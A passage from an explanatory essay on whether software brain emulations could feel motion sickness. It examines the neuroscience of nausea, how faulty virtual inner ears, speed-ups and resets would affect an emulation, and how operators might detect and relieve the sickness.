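If premises 1 to 3 are true, the emulation will act like a sick animal. An emulated person would complain, and an emulated mouse would avoid the flavour it drank beforehand. Suffering needs premise 4 as well. Someone who gave premises 1 to 3 a probability of 0.8 each and premise 4 only 0.2 would put the chance of suffering at 0.8³ × 0.2, or about 10 per cent. (The numbers are invented, and each assumes that the premises before it are true.)

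### Would the circuits be there?

An emulation by definition shares the original brain's causal structure, so an emulated mammal has the nausea circuits. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist quoted in *Can software suffer?* (2014), adds that the brain's higher functions follow from the functions that are copied. However, the systems that laboratories build and call emulations may not meet the definition.

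Zanichelli and colleagues set a demanding minimum that includes a complete, verified wiring diagram, connections that grow and disappear, and interacting systems of neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. They report that current models largely omit neuromodulation.

Their threshold for calling a model "whole brain" is looser, at 90 per cent of the neurons. In 2009 Azevedo and colleagues estimated that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, with 69 billion in the cerebellum and 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. Everything else, including the brainstem, has less than 1 billion, or about 0.8 per cent. A model could therefore leave out the entire brainstem, including all its relays for nausea, and still count as a whole brain. Its makers would need another way to keep the cortex awake, but the emulation might then have the original person's memories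 and lack the ordinary route to seasickness.

An emulation built from a complete wiring diagram could also get nausea wrong. Electron microscopes show which cells connect but very little about the molecules they use, and the mouse cells that cause sickness differ from their neighbours mainly in their molecules, such as cholecystokinin or cerebellin-2. A modeller without that information would have to guess how strongly and for how long these cells act. A wrong guess could make the emulation too resistant to nausea, or too prone to it if the guess weakened the cells that suppress nausea.

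### Would the signals violate its expectations?

The emulation's senses would not mismatch if designers simulated the inner ear correctly, which would take little computation. Whether there is a mismatch also depends on where the brain's expectations came from.

An emulation of one adult would still expect the signals that adult's body sent. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a different kind of emulation, Emma, whose makers average the brain scans of thousands of volunteers and then adjust the result by trial and error. Emma goes through the equivalent of several million years of brain activity before her mind half works, and about another million before she thinks coherently. Bradley and Saad use her to discuss other kinds of mistreatment, but her history matters for nausea too. If her makers did all that tuning in one virtual body, her brain would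 presumably come to expect whatever signals that body sent, even if its inner ear sent none. She might then feel sick only when moved to a body that sent the correct signals.

Even a body with perfect balance organs could violate an adult's expectations if it was the wrong size. Zanichelli and colleagues discuss the argument that learned movements and reflexes fit the limb lengths, weight and muscles of the original body. If the virtual head has 20 per cent more rotational inertia than the original, a neck command that used to turn it at 100 degrees per second will now turn it at about 83 (100/1.2), and the canals' signal will be about 17 degrees per second lower than predicted. This probably wouldn't cause trouble for long. People put on heavy helmets without getting ill, so a brain that can learn evidently corrects errors of this size. Zanichelli and colleagues attach the same condition,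 that the emulation can adapt, to the opposing view that a merely adequate body is enough.

### Would the circuits respond as they do in animals?

If a model reproduces the nerve activity and connections involved in nausea, it should reproduce the response. The best evidence is that mice showed signs of sickness when researchers activated their vestibular cells without moving the animals, and epilepsy patients felt nauseous when surgeons stimulated the insula. In both cases, artificially triggered nerve activity produced the response.

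One objection is that a digital computer works with rounded numbers, while a brain's voltages vary continuously. If brain activity is chaotic, tiny rounding errors will grow until the emulation's activity no longer matches the original's. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, reply that weather is also chaotic, and although computers cannot follow its exact course for long, they reproduce the size, speed and formation of hurricanes well. An emulation should reproduce nausea in the same way, because nausea builds up over minutes from the average conflict between the senses. Chaos might change when an emulation felt sick, but probably not whether it did.

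The neuroscientist Anil Seth raises a more specific objection in his Noema essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*. Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels found that some neurons apparently fire to clear their own metabolic waste. Seth concludes that a silicon part could replace such a neuron perfectly only if it had a metabolism too. This is a good argument about replacement parts in a living brain, but it is weaker against a simulation, which could calculate the build-up of waste and fire the virtual cell at the right moment. If modellers left out the waste, the firing would be wrong, and comparing it with recordings from a living brain could reveal the error.

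The more ordinary risk is a modelling mistake like those that caused endless firing in the fly models. In a mammal's brainstem, such a mistake could cause permanent nausea even if the virtual body were perfect.

### Would anyone feel it?

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes the rule that people should presume an emulation may have whatever mental life the original has, and act accordingly. If a software fault produces sensory input that would make a real mouse sick, the operators should treat the emulated mouse as sick.

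This is a rule for acting under uncertainty. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg said that people would probably never agree on whether software can suffer and that there was no easy way to prove it. The rule also allows for evidence against suffering, such as an emulation whose internal electrical activity looks nothing like the animal's, an example Sandberg gives in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*.

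Bradley and Saad reach a similar position through probability. They hold that a system deserves moral consideration if, on the evidence, there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests of its own. The 10 per cent chance in the invented example would surely qualify.

Such caution can require a lot of resources. BioEdge quotes Sandberg's worry that a ban on switching off damaged human emulations could leave many "patients" who need resources and have no realistic hope of a cure. Caution about nausea requires few resources, since it mostly means finishing the inner-ear software, so the principle is easier to defend here than in general.

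Seth, on the opposing side, argues that a simulated brain would be conscious only if consciousness is itself a computation, which he doubts. A simulated rainstorm, by comparison, makes nothing wet. He thinks being alive probably matters for consciousness, though he admits that he has no decisive argument and holds a minority view.

According to Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, sight consists of the brain's predictions about what is out there, while emotions depend on predictions that help regulate the body and keep it alive. He thinks this is why emotions feel good or bad. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) similarly describes hunger as a condition of a living body that matters to that body. Nausea fits these descriptions better than almost any other sensation, so if any feeling requires a living body, nausea should.

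However, motion sickness is a false alarm. A seasick sailor hasn't been poisoned, so nausea doesn't require the bodily condition it seems to signal, just as phantom limb pain doesn't require a limb. Seth could reply that the false alarm still occurs in a living body that can be harmed. Every creature known to have felt nausea was alive, so no observation so far can settle which view is right.

*From Maps to Metabolism* also makes the stronger claim that no mechanism can make and repair its own predictive model from within, and it treats this as mathematically proven. It relies on the biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that only a living system does this. The proof is disputed, and Chu and Ho concluded in 2006 that it was wrong.

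Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, conclude that a computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain "would experience next to nothing", so they would reject felt nausea in software. Their integrated information theory ties experience to the causal structure of the physical machine, and the chips in an ordinary computer are not connected like the neurons they simulate. If Tononi and Koch are right, an emulation moved to a machine with brain-like physical circuits might begin to feel nausea even though what it said stayed the same.

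In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) argue that calling a system a simulation does not prove that it lacks consciousness. Anyone who denies that it is conscious has to identify a structure that matters for consciousness and that the simulation lacks. Kanai and Ma require more than correct behaviour, because changes made inside the system must also have the same further effects as they would in the original. In an emulated mouse, silencing the virtual cerebellin-2 cells should therefore relieve the sickness, as killing the real cells does. A huge lookup table that stored the right response to every possible history of inputs could complain of seasickness at the right moments, but it would fail this test because it has no counterpart to those cells that could be silenced. Their conclusion holds only if consciousness depends on this kind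 of organisation, which Seth and Tononi both deny.

Klatzmann and Doerig divide the views that tie consciousness to biology into two types. According to what they call Type B, living tissue processes information in ways that no computer can. If this were true of nausea, the earlier premises would fail, because the emulation's cells or behaviour would differ measurably from the animal's. According to Type A, a computer could do all the same processing and still feel nothing. They imagine a patient in whom a chip has replaced a part of the brain crucial for consciousness. The patient behaves as before and insists on being conscious, but Type A implies that the experience may be gone. No experiment could confirm this, because every test of consciousness ultimately relies on what people report or do. Klatzmann and Doerig grant that Type A could still be true.

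Another view, which *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) calls organismic functionalism, holds that consciousness requires functions such as self-maintenance and regulating and sensing the body's internal state. On versions of this view that accept simulated organs, an emulation with virtual blood pressure, blood sugar and a gut would be a better candidate for felt nausea than one with only eyes and legs. Designers who added organs for realism might therefore make suffering more likely.

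Sandberg told Live Science that researchers would start to get philosophically relevant information once they could ask a human emulation whether it felt conscious and was in pain. A "yes" would not persuade Seth or Tononi, since a faithful copy would say yes whether or not it was conscious. A "no" might be more useful, because if an emulation of someone who always got seasick spent a day in a badly faulty body and reported no nausea, one of the first three premises would probably be false.

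The arguments do not settle premise 4, so the predictions below concern the bodily and behavioural response. That response is suffering only if somebody feels it.

### Five faults compared

No one has tested these faults in an emulated mammal. The predictions are inferred from the closest human cases and apply to an emulation of a healthy adult who is new to the body.

| Fault | Closest human case | Predicted nausea while moving | Predicted nausea while still |
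|---|---|---|---|
| No vestibular signal on either side | Loss of both balance organs | Slight to moderate at first | Little or none |
| Resting signal that never changes | Seated headset user with a moving view | Moderate, but severe in susceptible people | Little or none if upright |
| Offset on one side | Vestibular neuritis | Severe if the offset is large | Severe if the offset is large |
| Delayed vision | Headset with added lag | Moderate, and worse with fast head turns | None |
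| Mismatched avatar | Experiments on body ownership | Little or none, unless the neck is wrong | Little or none |

The prediction for the one-sided offset is the safest, because patients with neuritis vomit while lying still. A partial failure could also cause an offset. If a silent left nerve signals a turn of 90 degrees per second, a left nerve that fires 5 per cent too slowly signals a constant turn of about 4.5 degrees per second. A healthy brain can probably correct an error that small. However, real ears are unlikely to match perfectly, and the emulated brain would keep whatever correction it had learned for its original pair. A perfectly balanced virtual pair could therefore produce a small offset.

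It is hard to predict how an emulation would react to receiving no balance signals. The men who stayed well in the Atlantic storm had lost their balance organs long before, while the emulation would still expect signals from its own. People who lose both organs to the antibiotic gentamicin are a closer match. They typically complain of unsteadiness and bouncing vision rather than spinning, because both sides fail together. However, their loss usually takes days, while the emulation's would be instant.

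Seasick passengers often feel better lying down, but an emulation would probably do better to sit up and keep still if the software had frozen its otoliths in their upright state. If it lay down, the otoliths would keep signalling an upright head, which would conflict with what it saw and the pressure it felt on its back.

The prediction for the mismatched avatar rests on the weakest evidence, because the experiments on body ownership mostly did not ask about nausea.

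### Running faster or slower than life

An emulation need not run at the speed of a living brain. If it runs faster, any delay that is fixed in the outside world becomes longer by its own clock:

delay for the emulation = outside delay × running speed.

Suppose one computer calculates the balance signals immediately while another takes 20 milliseconds to draw the picture. At normal speed, an emulation that turns its head at 100 degrees per second sees a picture 2 degrees behind. At ten times normal speed, the 20 milliseconds last 200 milliseconds by the emulation's clock, so the same head turn leaves the picture 20 degrees behind. A delay of 48 milliseconds has made headset users sick, and speeding up the emulation raises the delay it experiences from less than half of that to more than four times as much.

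Ars Technica suggests that software brains could run a million times faster than ours. For an emulation at that speed, a 20-millisecond delay would last about five and a half hours. Slow emulations would have the advantage of shorter delays. Bradley and Saad mention a simulation of a human-scale cerebellum, with about 68 billion neurons, that ran 600 times slower than real time. For an emulation that slow, the same delay would last a thirtieth of a millisecond.

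Running an emulation faster or slower would not change how motion sick it felt if its brain, body and virtual world were fully synchronised. Seth points out that only the order of steps matters in an algorithm, so a microsecond or a million years could pass between two of them. He is contrasting algorithms with living brains, which cannot pause, but the same point applies to a synchronised emulation.

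How long the sickness lasts for the emulation also depends on how fast it runs. If operators leave a tenfold-speed emulation in a faulty body from six on Friday evening until eight on Monday morning, 62 hours pass for them and nearly 26 days for the emulation. A half-hour wait for technical support would be five hours of nausea. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports that Sandberg has asked whether emulations might have a right to run in real time, so they could take part in ordinary society. The delay before people respond to a complaint is another reason to avoid high speeds, at least until the body is known to be sound.

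### Frozen learning, resets and changing faults

If an emulation of a typical adult can learn normally and its sensory mismatch stays constant, it should recover as sailors do, within days or a few weeks of subjective time. This is an inference from people who could all learn, and an emulation might lack that ability.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing power needed for two kinds of emulation, one with very simple neurons and one with more detailed ones. Both leave out long-term changes in synapses, so neither could form new memories. A laboratory short of computing power might well build this kind of emulation first, and it is probably the worst kind to put in a faulty body. Its nausea would probably rise during the first hour and continue for as long as it kept moving. With a one-sided offset, it might feel that it was spinning for as long as it ran, because patients recover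 from such an offset mainly through changes in the brainstem and cerebellum.

Such an emulation would also give unreliable reports of its sickness. On the tenth day it might say that it had only just begun to feel unwell, because it could not remember the previous nine. But it also could not learn to dread the virtual room. If Oman's slow build-up of discomfort depends on the same missing processes, the sickness might never become as bad as a person's, though nobody knows the physical basis of that build-up.

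Restarting from a saved state could have the same effect in an emulation that can learn. Suppose an emulation takes three days of running to adapt, and its operators use it for 100 shifts of eight hours. It will be sick for about 72 of the 800 hours if each shift continues from the last, but for all 800 if every shift restarts from the original scan. In the second case, no copy will remember more than eight hours of sickness, and operators who hear only brief complaints might conclude that the problem is minor.

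The operators could instead save the emulation's state after the third day and start every later shift from there. But that copy would have adapted to a faulty inner ear, so they would have to keep the fault or remove it slowly.

The brain may be unable to adapt to a fault that keeps changing, as the recurring attacks of Ménière's disease suggest. Regular software updates could cause the same problem. If each update changes the balance signals and adaptation takes three days, weekly updates would leave the emulation sick three days out of seven, and daily ones all the time. Alternating between the same two versions should be less harmful if, as Reason thought, the brain stores its old expectations.

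### Virtual painkillers

Sandberg suggests preventing suffering in emulated animals by giving them virtual painkillers or leaving out the pain systems altogether. He told Ars Technica that these could be much better than real drugs, because "you literally leave out the signals that would correspond to pain". The article notes that this assumes pain is the only source of an animal's suffering.

An emulated mouse in a virtual laboratory might have a painkiller that works, so it does not squeal when a researcher pinches its tail. But if its inner ear always signals that it is at rest, it could feel sick from the moment it starts to run about. Mice cannot vomit, and this one would not be in pain, so it would not squeal either. A welfare inspector who checked only for pain would miss the nausea and approve the experiment.

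"Leaving out the signals" could mean several things in practice, with different effects on nausea.

| Intervention | Effect on pain | Predicted effect on nausea | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence the nociceptors in the body software | Removes pain that starts in the body | None on motion-induced nausea | The emulation won't notice injuries |
| Simulate an opioid throughout the brain | Reduces it | Probably worse during head movements if the canals work; uncertain if they are stuck | Needs accurate drug receptors everywhere |
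| Silence the CGRP neurons in the parabrachial nucleus | Reduces the distress more than the sensation | Probably reduces it without removing it | Less learning from danger and a weaker response to suffocation |

Silencing the nociceptors is closest to Sandberg's description and the easiest to do, since it doesn't require changing the brain model. Evidence from patients with familial dysautonomia suggests that it would leave nausea intact. The one likely exception is nausea that begins in a simulated gut, if the programmer also silenced the vagus nerve.

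The prediction for opioids comes from the remifentanil experiments. It is less certain for stuck canals, which would give the drug less to spoil.

A programmer could activate only the opioid receptors in an emulation's spinal cord and leave those in the cerebellum and brainstem alone, whereas a real opioid in the blood reaches every receptor it fits. The emulation might get pain relief with little or no extra nausea. Nobody can test this cleanly in a person, because drugs injected near the spinal cord spread upwards.

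Judging by the mouse experiments, silencing the parabrachial neurons is the only intervention likely to relieve nausea as well as pain. Its other effects make it an extreme measure for a problem that better inner-ear software would solve.

### Remedies for the nausea itself

Consistent sensory inputs should work best because they remove the cause without altering the brain. If designers can't supply them yet, they can reduce the motion instead. An emulation sitting at a virtual desk in a still room receives few conflicting signals. When it needs to go elsewhere, the software can move it there instantly, as many games do, instead of gliding it through the space between.

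The next option is to remove the vestibular signal on both sides, mainly to repair a one-sided fault. This should stop the false spinning at once. It would require destructive surgery in a patient, but in an emulation an operator could reverse it by switching the signals back on. It might cause some nausea until the brain adjusted. It would also leave the emulation unsteady, with a view that bounced as it walked, so it is a poor choice for anyone who has to move about much.

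Simulated antiemetics are less certain to work, because a drug has an effect only if the model includes what it acts on, and many current models contain no neuromodulators. Scopolamine would require the right family of acetylcholine receptors, in the right cells and with the right strength. In a model that had them, it would probably relieve the nausea, but it might also slow adaptation.

Unlike a living animal, an emulation can be paused. No time passes for it while the program is stopped, so its nausea neither worsens nor fades. If the operators pause an emulation at the height of its nausea and resume it a month later, it should feel exactly as sick as before, because the averages in Oman's model can decay only while the brain is running. Pausing can therefore protect the emulation while somebody fixes the software, but to recover, it has to run with its eyes closed and its head still,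 or in a repaired body.

Operators could also restore a copy saved before the sickness began. That would end the nausea immediately but also erase everything the emulation had learned or experienced since the copy was saved. Sandberg described such losses to Live Science as partial deaths that might not seem as bad as ordinary ones. Operators should ask a human emulation beforehand whether it would accept losing an afternoon's memories.

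If a human emulation develops a new fault in its sensory inputs, it would make sense for its operators to pause it, correct the inputs and then resume. If it has lived with the fault for weeks, they should restore the normal signal gradually, because its brain will have adapted to the abnormal one.

### Detecting nausea without a report

Emulated mice could not complain of nausea, and perhaps many early human emulations could not either. Sandberg warns in Live Science that flawed scans could produce brain-damaged emulations that people would have a duty to look after. Gizmodo quotes an older argument by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who expected the first conscious machines to have all sorts of deficits, to feel them, and to have nobody to represent them on an ethics committee. In Bradley and Saad's story, Emma spends the equivalent of about a million years in a state like dreaming or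 psychosis, and could not coherently tell anyone if she felt sick.

An operator can record every cell in the model, which no doctor can do with a patient. The easiest signs to check are those of the sensory mismatch itself. The vestibulo-ocular reflex should have a gain close to 1, and the eyes should not drift when the head is still. The brainstem cells that normally fall quiet during the animal's own movements should do so. If they fire as though someone had pushed the head, the brain is receiving signals it did not expect. These checks would reveal a conflict but not whether it had caused nausea. People who have adapted to a one-sided vestibular loss can feel well even though their eyes drift in the dark. In monkeys, the brainstem cells didn't respond to moving stripes at all, so recordings from them might not show sickness caused by visual motion alone.

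Recordings further along the pathway would be more closely tied to nausea. The candidates for recording are the vestibular cells that contain cholecystokinin or cerebellin-2, their targets in the nucleus of the solitary tract, and the CGRP neurons. Any of these can mislead on its own. The CGRP neurons, for example, would also be active if the emulation were in pain. The pattern across all of them should be more reliable, especially if it appears when the head moves and fades when the head is still. A further problem for human emulations is that most of these cell types are known only from mice.

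An emulation without a stomach or sweat glands would still contain the neurons that control them. Its brainstem might send commands for retching, sweating or a drop in heat production, and the body software would discard them because it had no organs to receive them. Logging these commands would take almost no effort, but it would miss much of the nausea, because people are often nauseated without retching, and mice never retch.

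Operators could also start two runs from the same saved state, one with correct signals and one with the fault. Because the brains would start out identical, lasting differences beyond the usual random variation would come from the fault. Researchers cannot make this comparison with animals. The test would mean deliberately making one copy sick, which would be a harm under Sandberg's principle, so it is easier to justify when the faulty body is already in use.

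The same method allows a version of the flavour test. The emulated mouse drinks one flavour in the faulty body and another in the correct one, and later chooses between them with the fault switched off. If it avoids the first flavour, something about the faulty body was probably unpleasant. But a mouse with frozen synapses can't learn, so it would choose at random however sick it had been. The test would therefore miss nausea in the emulations least able to recover from it.
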